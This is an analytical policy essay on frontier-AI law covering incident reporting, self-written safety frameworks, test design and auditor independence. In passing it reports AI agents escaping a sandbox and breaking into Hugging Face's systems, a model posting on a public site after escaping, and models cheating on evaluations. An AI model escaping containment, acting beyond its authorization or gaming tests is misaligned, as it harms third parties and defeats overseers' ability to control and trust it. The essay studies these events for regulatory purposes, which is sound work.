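The bill that New York first passed was broader. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a "safety incident" could include a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", or a critical failure of technical controls. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so people could still have argued about whether it qualified. But nobody would have had to prove deception, and that part of the bill had no exception for evaluations. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed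 his vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered the hack.

New York may be able to close some of these gaps without a new statute, under the rulemaking authority that Pozza, Scott and White describe in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Exposing personal data might count as such a breach, but KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

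| Law | In force in July 2026 | Would it have required a report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Doubtful; depends on deception and increased risk | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, original bill | Never took effect | Probably | 72 hours from learning of the incident, or facts supporting a reasonable belief in it |
| New York, as amended | No | Doubtful, as in California | 72 hours; from a determination, in the governor's description |
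| Illinois | No | Doubtful, as in California | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| EU | Yes | More likely, especially under the code | Without undue delay; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code |

In Europe, OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion for pre-market testing applied because it was testing an unreleased model. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but it was a signatory under close public scrutiny, so its report doesn't prove that the law required one.

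A report to any of these authorities would not necessarily have informed the public. California and Illinois both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The reports also need little detail. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) has the same list. Arnold and Llerena suggest questions whose answers would give officials much more information, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

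### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for "potential serious incidents", which OpenAI defines to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

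The definition closely matches the Hugging Face attack, but it may be too narrow. It would not cover a model that wiped a hospital's records without exposing them, because no confidential information would be compromised. It might also not cover a model that escaped its sandbox and only posted something on a public website, as another of OpenAI's models had done that summer. The passages that Engadget quotes call for monitoring but not for developers to report what they find. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect its model breaking into another company and still argue that it did not have to tell the state.

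Critics of OpenAI's motives can quote the company itself. In 2025, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* urged the state to exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules and warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to an environmental law that it blamed for making housing much harder to build. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the letter also argued that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not. By that reasoning, mandatory monitoring would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, which is the "moat" that Darren Kimura described. The proposal's merits don't depend on OpenAI's motives, and legislators could reduce the company's advantage by applying the monitoring duty only to large developers.

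In September, OpenAI backed four California bills and called for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The bills cover independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats. As the Examiner describes them, none would change the definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

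### Reporting more without flooding officials

A duty to report dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone could produce too many reports to be useful, because AI models misbehave all the time in tests that developers run to find out how they misbehave. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran 100,000 tests a month and its models cheated in 1% of them, that developer alone would have to file 1,000 reports a month if every case had to be reported. Officials would stop reading them. Worse, the developer could cut the number by making its tests easier.

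This objection defeats a duty to report every failure, but it has much less force against a narrower duty. Legislators could require a report whenever a model acts without authorisation on systems or people outside its test environment, whether or not it causes harm and whatever the test was meant to measure. This rule would cover the Hugging Face attack, without any debate about whether the agents were deceptive, but would not cover cheating inside a sealed sandbox.

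A rule of this kind would also give developers a reason to build better sandboxes instead of easier tests. A developer could set its models the hardest hacking problems it could devise and owe no incident report, as long as the sandbox contained them. Theft of model weights should also be reportable, even if nobody gets hurt, because waiting for an injury wastes time officials could use to respond.

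Arnold and Llerena propose several ways to keep the reporting burden down. In an emergency, a developer could send a simple notice at once and the details after resolving the problem. Developers could put less urgent findings, including patterns of cheating inside the sandbox, in a periodic summary, with some aggregated or anonymised. A regulator with narrow rulemaking powers could drop categories that had become familiar and add new ones. The law would also have to set a minimum level of testing, so that developers couldn't reduce their reports by testing less.

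A developer might still avoid reporting escapes by not looking for them. OpenAI's monitoring proposal would help if legislators paired it with a duty to report and, as Illinois does, started the reporting period when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Birch then couldn't avoid reporting by ignoring its logs, or delay it until its committee met.

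## Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

A large developer's safety framework can bind it more tightly than anything else in SB 53. The law sets ten topics, but the developer decides what to say about each, and no official has to approve the text. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, so a commitment it could have left out becomes a legal duty.

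A developer can redact passages from the public version of its framework to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

### The penalty on precision

Alder and Birch must both explain how they deal with models that are good at hacking. Alder's framework includes this commitment:

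> If a model completes more than 20% of the attacks in our hacking test, outside testers will spend at least ten working days trying to defeat its safeguards before we release it.

Birch's framework covers the same risk more loosely:

> We take cyber risk seriously and apply the safeguards that we judge appropriate to each model's capabilities.

Each company then trains a model that completes 24% of the attacks. Alder's outside testers start late and get only eight days before the release. Birch hires no testers, and a manager judges the existing safeguards appropriate in a two-line memo. Alder knows far more about its model's weaknesses, but it has broken the law and could pay up to $1 million, while Birch has complied with its framework.

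The risk grows with the number of commitments. Suppose Alder's framework contains twelve commitments as precise as this one, and Alder has a 5% chance of missing each in a year. If the misses are independent, Alder has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of missing at least one. Its lawyers could reduce that to 14% by deleting nine of the twelve, without changing how Alder tests its models.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which matters little to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Legislators cut it from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis. Bad publicity may worry Alder more than the fine, but journalists can catch a developer breaking a promise only if the promise is specific enough to check. Alder's hospital customers value its testing, but Alder can satisfy them by running the tests and publishing the results. It doesn't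 need to promise the tests in advance, and SB 53 gives it a reason to avoid doing so.

### What two developers promise about hacking

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels of dangerous cyber capability, "High" and the more severe "Critical". OpenAI undertakes not to release a model that reaches High until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at that point until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

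Anthropic published a less detailed document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, sorts capabilities into tiers and explains "our approach to mitigations", which is all SB 53 requires. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and wants stricter rules. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher objects that Anthropic attached no binding mitigations to the tiers. On this account, Anthropic would not have to apply any particular safeguard to a model that reached its top tier for hacking, whereas OpenAI would have to stop development.

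OpenAI's promise is easier to break and therefore more useful to the public, but it may be weaker than it looks. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Nolan that the framework requires OpenAI to implement certain safeguards before continuing development, but the sentence Nolan quotes requires only that OpenAI has "specified" them. Unless another part of the framework requires more, OpenAI could specify the safeguards, resume training and build them later.

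### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model's safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, describes this as OpenAI's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold.

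One of the safeguards for the High level protects against misalignment, which here means a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The framework calls for this safeguard when OpenAI uses a High-level model heavily internally. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of triggering this requirement and releasing a model without meeting it. Gallagher points out that OpenAI conceded on page 29 of that model's system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

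OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that its framework's extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently for extended periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

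OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But that reading makes the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI admits it can't measure definitively. The company relied on substitute tests and internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Neither Calvin nor two other commentators whom Gallagher cites, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording ambiguous.

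The timing also counts against OpenAI. It explained the wording in the system card it published with the model, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. If a developer could wait until release day to decide what its framework means, the duty to comply with it would rarely constrain the developer. A court might treat such an explanation as a change to the framework. SB 53 would then require OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification, and it's unclear whether a passage in a system card would meet that requirement.

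SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements could protect OpenAI against a claim by the state that it misstated its compliance, but not against a claim that it failed to comply. If a court held that the framework required the safeguards, the exception would not excuse OpenAI for failing to comply, even if it sincerely read the framework differently.

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on GPT-5.3-Codex has followed. Attorney General Rob Bonta has instead acted on the Hugging Face attack. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges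 it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he sued the company on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. But the complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

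A vague promise can also get a developer into trouble under those older laws. The state contrasts OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight with weeks of missed signs that its agents had escaped. A court could find those assurances misleading even though neither contains a number. Birch's claim that it takes cyber risk seriously would be harder to disprove.

The attack also revived the argument from February. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, so Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. He also thought that, on a plain reading of the framework, the models had reached the Critical level. But he acknowledged to Nolan that the threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and that the attack might not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.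 According to Constantin, it slowed work on a newer model, Astra, the following month over critical cyber risk.

Gallagher describes two more companies that read their own frameworks narrowly.

| Company | Trigger in its framework | What had to follow | What it released | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High cyber capability | Safeguards against misalignment | GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High | The safeguards apply only alongside long-range autonomy |
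| Google | An update with "a material increase in performance" | New evaluations | An updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test; Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | Evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered it; Google later added that it had run more |
| xAI | Lying more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | No release | Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The threshold didn't apply to a coding model |

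Google's case is the least certain. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update, and Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. xAI's departure was the easiest to see, because anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%. It happened in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it had no legal consequences for xAI. If it happened today, xAI would face more legal risk than a rival that had promised only to "monitor honesty".

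### How a developer can weaken its framework

SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its safety framework at any time, so it can remove an inconvenient commitment instead of breaking it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that a company can discard a commitment "even at the expense of public safety" simply by publishing an update.

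Suppose Birch had promised outside testing. It drops the promise on 1 May, releases an untested model on 2 May, and publishes the new framework on 31 May. The Attorney General could argue that the old version remained binding until Birch published the new one, but the Act doesn't say when a change takes effect. It would also be hard to prove that Birch decided before the release rather than inventing the date after someone complained.

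Publishing a framework still helps outsiders notice when a developer drops a commitment. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensifies, and two months later it publicly abandoned one of its own commitments.

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy built on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards or pause development. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause when the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher calls the earlier policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made.

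Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and often couldn't tell whether a model had definitely crossed one. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the collective action Anthropic had hoped for hadn't happened. It also said that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone, and cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

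Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily meet them. It rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. The company would have complied with only the letter of its own rules. Retreating openly was more honest, but the public still lost the commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said in remarks that Gallagher quotes that the commitment to slow down also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But his account suggests that a strict promise can distort the measurements that trigger it, and less careful companies may be worse at resisting that pressure.

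The new policy includes a roadmap of public goals rather than "hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress on them. Anthropic will also publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to the models available in February. Readers may therefore learn more about these risks than before but have fewer promises to hold Anthropic to.

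SB 53 had almost no bearing on any of this, because the Responsible Scaling Policy was not Anthropic's framework under the Act. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it gave the policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. It then wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept the older policy voluntary, so the 30-day rule didn't apply to the February rewrite. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company will use separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from what the policy covers.

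Keeping two documents is defensible. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to describe best practice even where that goes beyond the law, and it would probably publish fewer goals if it could be penalized for missing any of them. SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

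But the arrangement defeats much of the law's purpose. Legislators wanted to hold developers to the promises they were already making, and Anthropic's most detailed promises are in the document that the state can't enforce as a framework. Gallagher predicts that other companies will follow. So far, Anthropic's compliance framework is the best evidence that the penalty on precision affects how companies write, but it comes from only one company. OpenAI, for example, argued over what its Preparedness Framework meant, but in the reply that Nolan reports, it did not claim that the law left it free to ignore the document.

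### The case for leaving developers free

A legislature could avoid these problems by writing the commitments itself, but it might write bad ones. For example, it might base a statute's heaviest duties on quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic's models now pass most of these tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The statute would now impose its heaviest duties on models that might or might not be dangerous.

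Ziosi defends SB 53's approach on similar grounds. Dean Ball, who also proposed basing regulation on the company instead of the model, considers SB 53's lack of prescription arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in the question, but this doesn't affect his argument about speed.

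These arguments are persuasive about numbers and methods, but they are a much weaker defence of Birch's sentence. Nobody knows whether 20% is the right score at which to call in outside testers, but that doesn't justify letting a developer name no score. If the state wants evidence for later laws, it learns more from a threshold that a developer has published and explained, even a wrong one, than from a promise to do what is appropriate.

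### Making vague promises harder to write

Lawmakers could specify what each framework must contain without setting the thresholds themselves. For each catastrophic risk, a developer would have to name a test, the result that calls for action, the action, the person responsible, and the date or event by which the action must happen. Birch could still choose a ridiculously high threshold, such as its model completing 95% of the attacks, but customers and officials could compare that with Alder's 20% and ask Birch to explain the difference.

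A stricter minimum would also govern the substance. ARI notes that SB 53 doesn't require a company to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk, even one it has identified in a system already in use. Requiring mitigation in that case would be a modest start, and legislators could write the requirement without settling any scientific question. For more detailed requirements, ARI would let agencies turn the industry's best practices into formal standards.

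Gallagher would have neither legislators nor developers write those standards. In American accounting, for example, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the rules that auditors check companies against. For AI, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to develop the methods. No such system exists yet. Without better standards, independent audits would mostly confirm that Birch had done the little it promised.

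Courts could also read ambiguous frameworks against the companies that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies. If a commitment had two reasonable readings, the developer would have to follow the stricter one unless it had published a clarification well before the event. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to provide the misalignment safeguards if a court found the Codex wording as ambiguous as OpenAI said it was. Legislators would need to state the rule explicitly, because courts tend to read laws that impose penalties in the defendant's favour. The rule wouldn't help with Birch's sentence, which has no stricter reading to enforce. The law would also need to require minimum content in frameworks, or developers would respond by writing more sentences like Birch's.

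Weakening a framework should also take longer than strengthening it. A developer could add safeguards immediately but would have to publish any reduction 30 days before it took effect, and the old version would apply to any model released in the meantime. This would stop Birch from dropping its outside testing the day before a release. A regulator should be able to waive the delay, because a developer might otherwise be stuck for a month with a test that had turned out to be useless. Banning weakening altogether would be a mistake, because Anthropic probably would not have published its original policy in 2023 if it had been unable to change it.

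Official templates would make all of this easier to check. New York's new office could issue one under its rulemaking power, and California has yet to decide how detailed its frameworks should be. If a template had only headings, every company would fill it with the same stock paragraphs. Blanks for the test, the score and the deadline would make evasive answers obvious and require the same precision from every large developer. Alder's lawyers would then have no reason to delete nine of its twelve commitments, because they could not make its framework as vague as Birch's used to be.

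## Tests, disclosures and audits

Suppose California now required precise frameworks and Birch copied Alder's promise to bring in outside testers if a model completes more than 20% of the attacks in the company's hacking test. The two companies' models are equally good at hacking. Birch can still avoid the outside testers, because it decides how to run the test.

### Passing your own test

Birch gives its model one attempt at each attack, and the model completes 12% of them. Alder gives its model ten attempts. If every attack had the same 12% chance of success on each independent attempt, Alder's model would complete about 72% of them (1 − 0.88^10). The real figure would be lower, because the model would fail at some attacks however often it tried, but it could easily be above 20%. Criminals can also try more than once, so Alder's score is a better guide to the danger. But Alder must bring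 in the outside testers because of that score, while Birch releases its model on time.

Birch could also choose a test made up of attacks that its model is bad at carrying out. It could test the model in January, train it for two more months, and publish the January score in March. Or it could report only averages. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests in nine subjects but only 50% in biology averages 94%.

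The state laws do little to prevent this. The Illinois General Assembly's May text, which follows California's wording here, requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" and their results. That phrase may rule out the January score, since the model Birch tested in January isn't quite the one it released. But the requirement covers only assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework, and the text doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets or which tools it may use.

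Birch would have to justify a redaction, but it can leave the number of attempts out of a summary without explanation. The Attorney General could argue that reporting "12%" without that number is materially misleading. Birch would reply that developers often report scores from a single attempt, and that it published the figure in good faith.

Legislators could require developers to publish the test conditions along with the score, including the version tested, the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed. Readers could then discount Birch's 12%, but they would still have to trust Birch's account of the conditions.

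### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence so far of how companies respond when they must test an AI system and publish the results. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers in the city from using certain automated tools to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post the results and tell applicants about the tool, but the law sets no limit on how biased the tool may be.

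For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then verified the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Results were similar for the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

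The researchers could not show that any of the roughly 95% of employers that posted no audit was breaking the law. The law covers only a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. Applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives the score. An employer that posted nothing might also have had no such tool, been waiting for an auditor, or sent its notices by email.

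Outsiders can't tell from an employer's silence whether it is obeying the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results were also remarkably good. An audit divides the rate at which a tool selects each group by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the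 researchers don't know why.

An employer with bad audit results has good reason to keep them private. The fine for ignoring Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing the results would give plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination case that could cost much more. A disclosure law with small fines therefore tends to produce favorable disclosures, because companies with bad results would rather risk the fine.

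The test could also hide bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises city guidance that appears to merge data from different jobs and different employers. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 25% of women for one job, and 25% of men and 50% of women for another. If each group has the same number of applicants, the tool selects 37.5% of each sex overall. The impact ratio is 0.5 for each job but 1.0 for the merged data.

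The Cornell study is limited because it took place less than five months after the law took effect and its sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. But a later official review also found serious problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* reports that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group.

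City officials had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. The city has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

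The city could deal with much of this by requiring any employer that uses hiring software to file a short signed statement of why the law does or doesn't cover it. An employer could still interpret the rules in its own favour, but officials would have a statement to check, and failing to file one would be a breach.

### The test that Volkswagen didn't control

Many of the silent employers in New York may have acted legally, but Volkswagen broke the law. It programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test from clues such as the movement of the steering wheel, and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. American law specifically bans such "defeat devices", and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in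 2017.

The cars had passed official laboratory tests for years. The problem came to light after researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to a few diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted far more than the laboratory results implied. California regulators then ran their own tests and questioned the company until it admitted what it had done.

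Birch's single-attempt test differs from a defeat device because Birch doesn't alter the model to deceive anyone, and no frontier law forbids a weak test. Both tricks still depend on the company knowing, or deciding, what the test will be. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can partly correct for this by giving it ten attempts themselves. But the public version may refuse to hack anything, and the developer can close a tester's account. Outsiders can't test a model that the company uses only internally.

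Legislators could give independent testers access to models, including internal ones and versions without the usual refusals, and let the testers choose their tests without announcing them in advance. The European Commission can already evaluate models itself, but officials in the three states can't.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

An independent audit is the usual remedy when a company assesses its own work. Its value depends heavily on who hires the auditor, as a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

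Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

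Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

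The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to random assignment, the repeated measurements or the change in pay. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI safety, because a second technician can measure the same chimney. But legislators have mostly chosen a system like Gujarat's old one for AI.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The audit duty in Illinois starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The May text bars either party from having a "financial interest" in the other, and bars the developer from tying payment to the results. According to National Law Review's summary, the signed Act also requires auditors to be free from financial conflicts. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in Birch or collecting a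 bonus for a clean report.

They don't remove the incentive that distorted audits in Gujarat. Suppose Birch pays its auditor $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the work for five years. A harsh first report could cost the auditor $8 million in later fees, although no payment formally depends on the result. The May text doesn't define "financial interest" or require developers to change auditors after a set number of years. It also has no rule for what happens if Birch sees a critical draft, dismisses the auditor and hires another. Birch must publish within 30 days of "receiving the audit report", so it could argue that it never received the first one.

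The access rules are better. The May text entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for model weights or instructions for making a pathogen, but if Birch applied them to its test logs, an auditor might be unable to check the published score. The text also covers materials, not the model, so Birch could argue that the auditor has no right to run its own tests.

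The auditor must then report whether the developer has "substantially complied". Lawyers usually take this to mean meeting a law's essential requirements despite minor lapses, but the May text doesn't define it. If Alder gave its outside testers nine days instead of the ten it promised, failing the whole company would be absurd. But a developer that kept eleven commitments and broke the twelfth, on biological weapons, might also claim to have substantially complied. The May text deals with this by requiring a description of any "material deviations". The signed Act may be looser. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as having the auditor explain each deviation if the developer has not substantially complied.

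A vague framework makes a bad report unlikely, and a bad report has modest consequences. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. The Attorney General can't fine a company for a bad report, but can sue over a violation the report describes, such as failing to follow the framework. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the May text, even the copy that officials can ask to see is "subject to the redactions". California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation.

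Illinois could bring its system closer to Gujarat's reformed one without a new tax. Levi and colleagues note that the state agency may charge large developers fees, in equal proportion, to cover the cost of administering the Act. Legislators could add the cost of audits to those fees and let the agency choose the auditors. Birch would still pay, but its auditor would have no reason to please it.

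### California: approved auditors, voluntary audits

California took another approach in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers.

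Neither law requires Birch to have an audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that developers need not hire a verification organisation to operate in the state. A company that wants an assessment can choose the assessor and pay it at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. SB 813 gives the assessor no right of access, so its access depends on the contract.

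Legislators also changed SB 813's definition of an audit. In an earlier version, a covered audit assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. That kind of audit is easier to standardise, but a company could pass it with a well-run process for a weak test, such as one that gives its model only one attempt at each attack.

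The rules on auditors taking jobs with clients also became weaker. A draft of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job "while participating in the audit". An auditor could apply for a job at Birch as soon as its audit ended, unless the law's general standard of independence prevented it.

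Developers may still want audits to use in court. Early versions of SB 813 would have given a certified developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one would have created a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is a sensible compromise, because a developer that fooled its auditor shouldn't escape liability. But under AB 1405 the auditor delivers the report to the client, and SB 813 doesn't require the client to publish it. Birch could commission an audit, show a good report to the jury, and keep quiet about a bad one unless the other side obtained it. Some New York employers seem to have done much the same with their bias audits.

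| Law | Must the company have an audit? | Who picks and pays the auditor | Access guaranteed to the auditor | What a bad report triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, if it decides that its tool is covered | The employer | Left mostly to the auditor and employer | Publication; no penalty for bias under this law |
| Illinois | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Publication with redactions; possible suit over the violations described |
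| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company that wants the audit | None under SB 813 beyond the contract | A report to the client; possible use in court |

### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Audits of frontier AI can be expensive. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois would require to be audited, so cost is a weak objection there. It would be a stronger objection if legislators also required audits of small developers.

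OpenAI covered the cost by providing the access free. METR used a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack, and OpenAI limited what METR could examine. METR's report was still unflattering, so an auditor that depends on a company's help can produce useful evidence. But OpenAI had invited the investigation under intense public scrutiny. A less cooperative developer could refuse access or offer too little, and an investigator without $400,000 would have to accept that decision.

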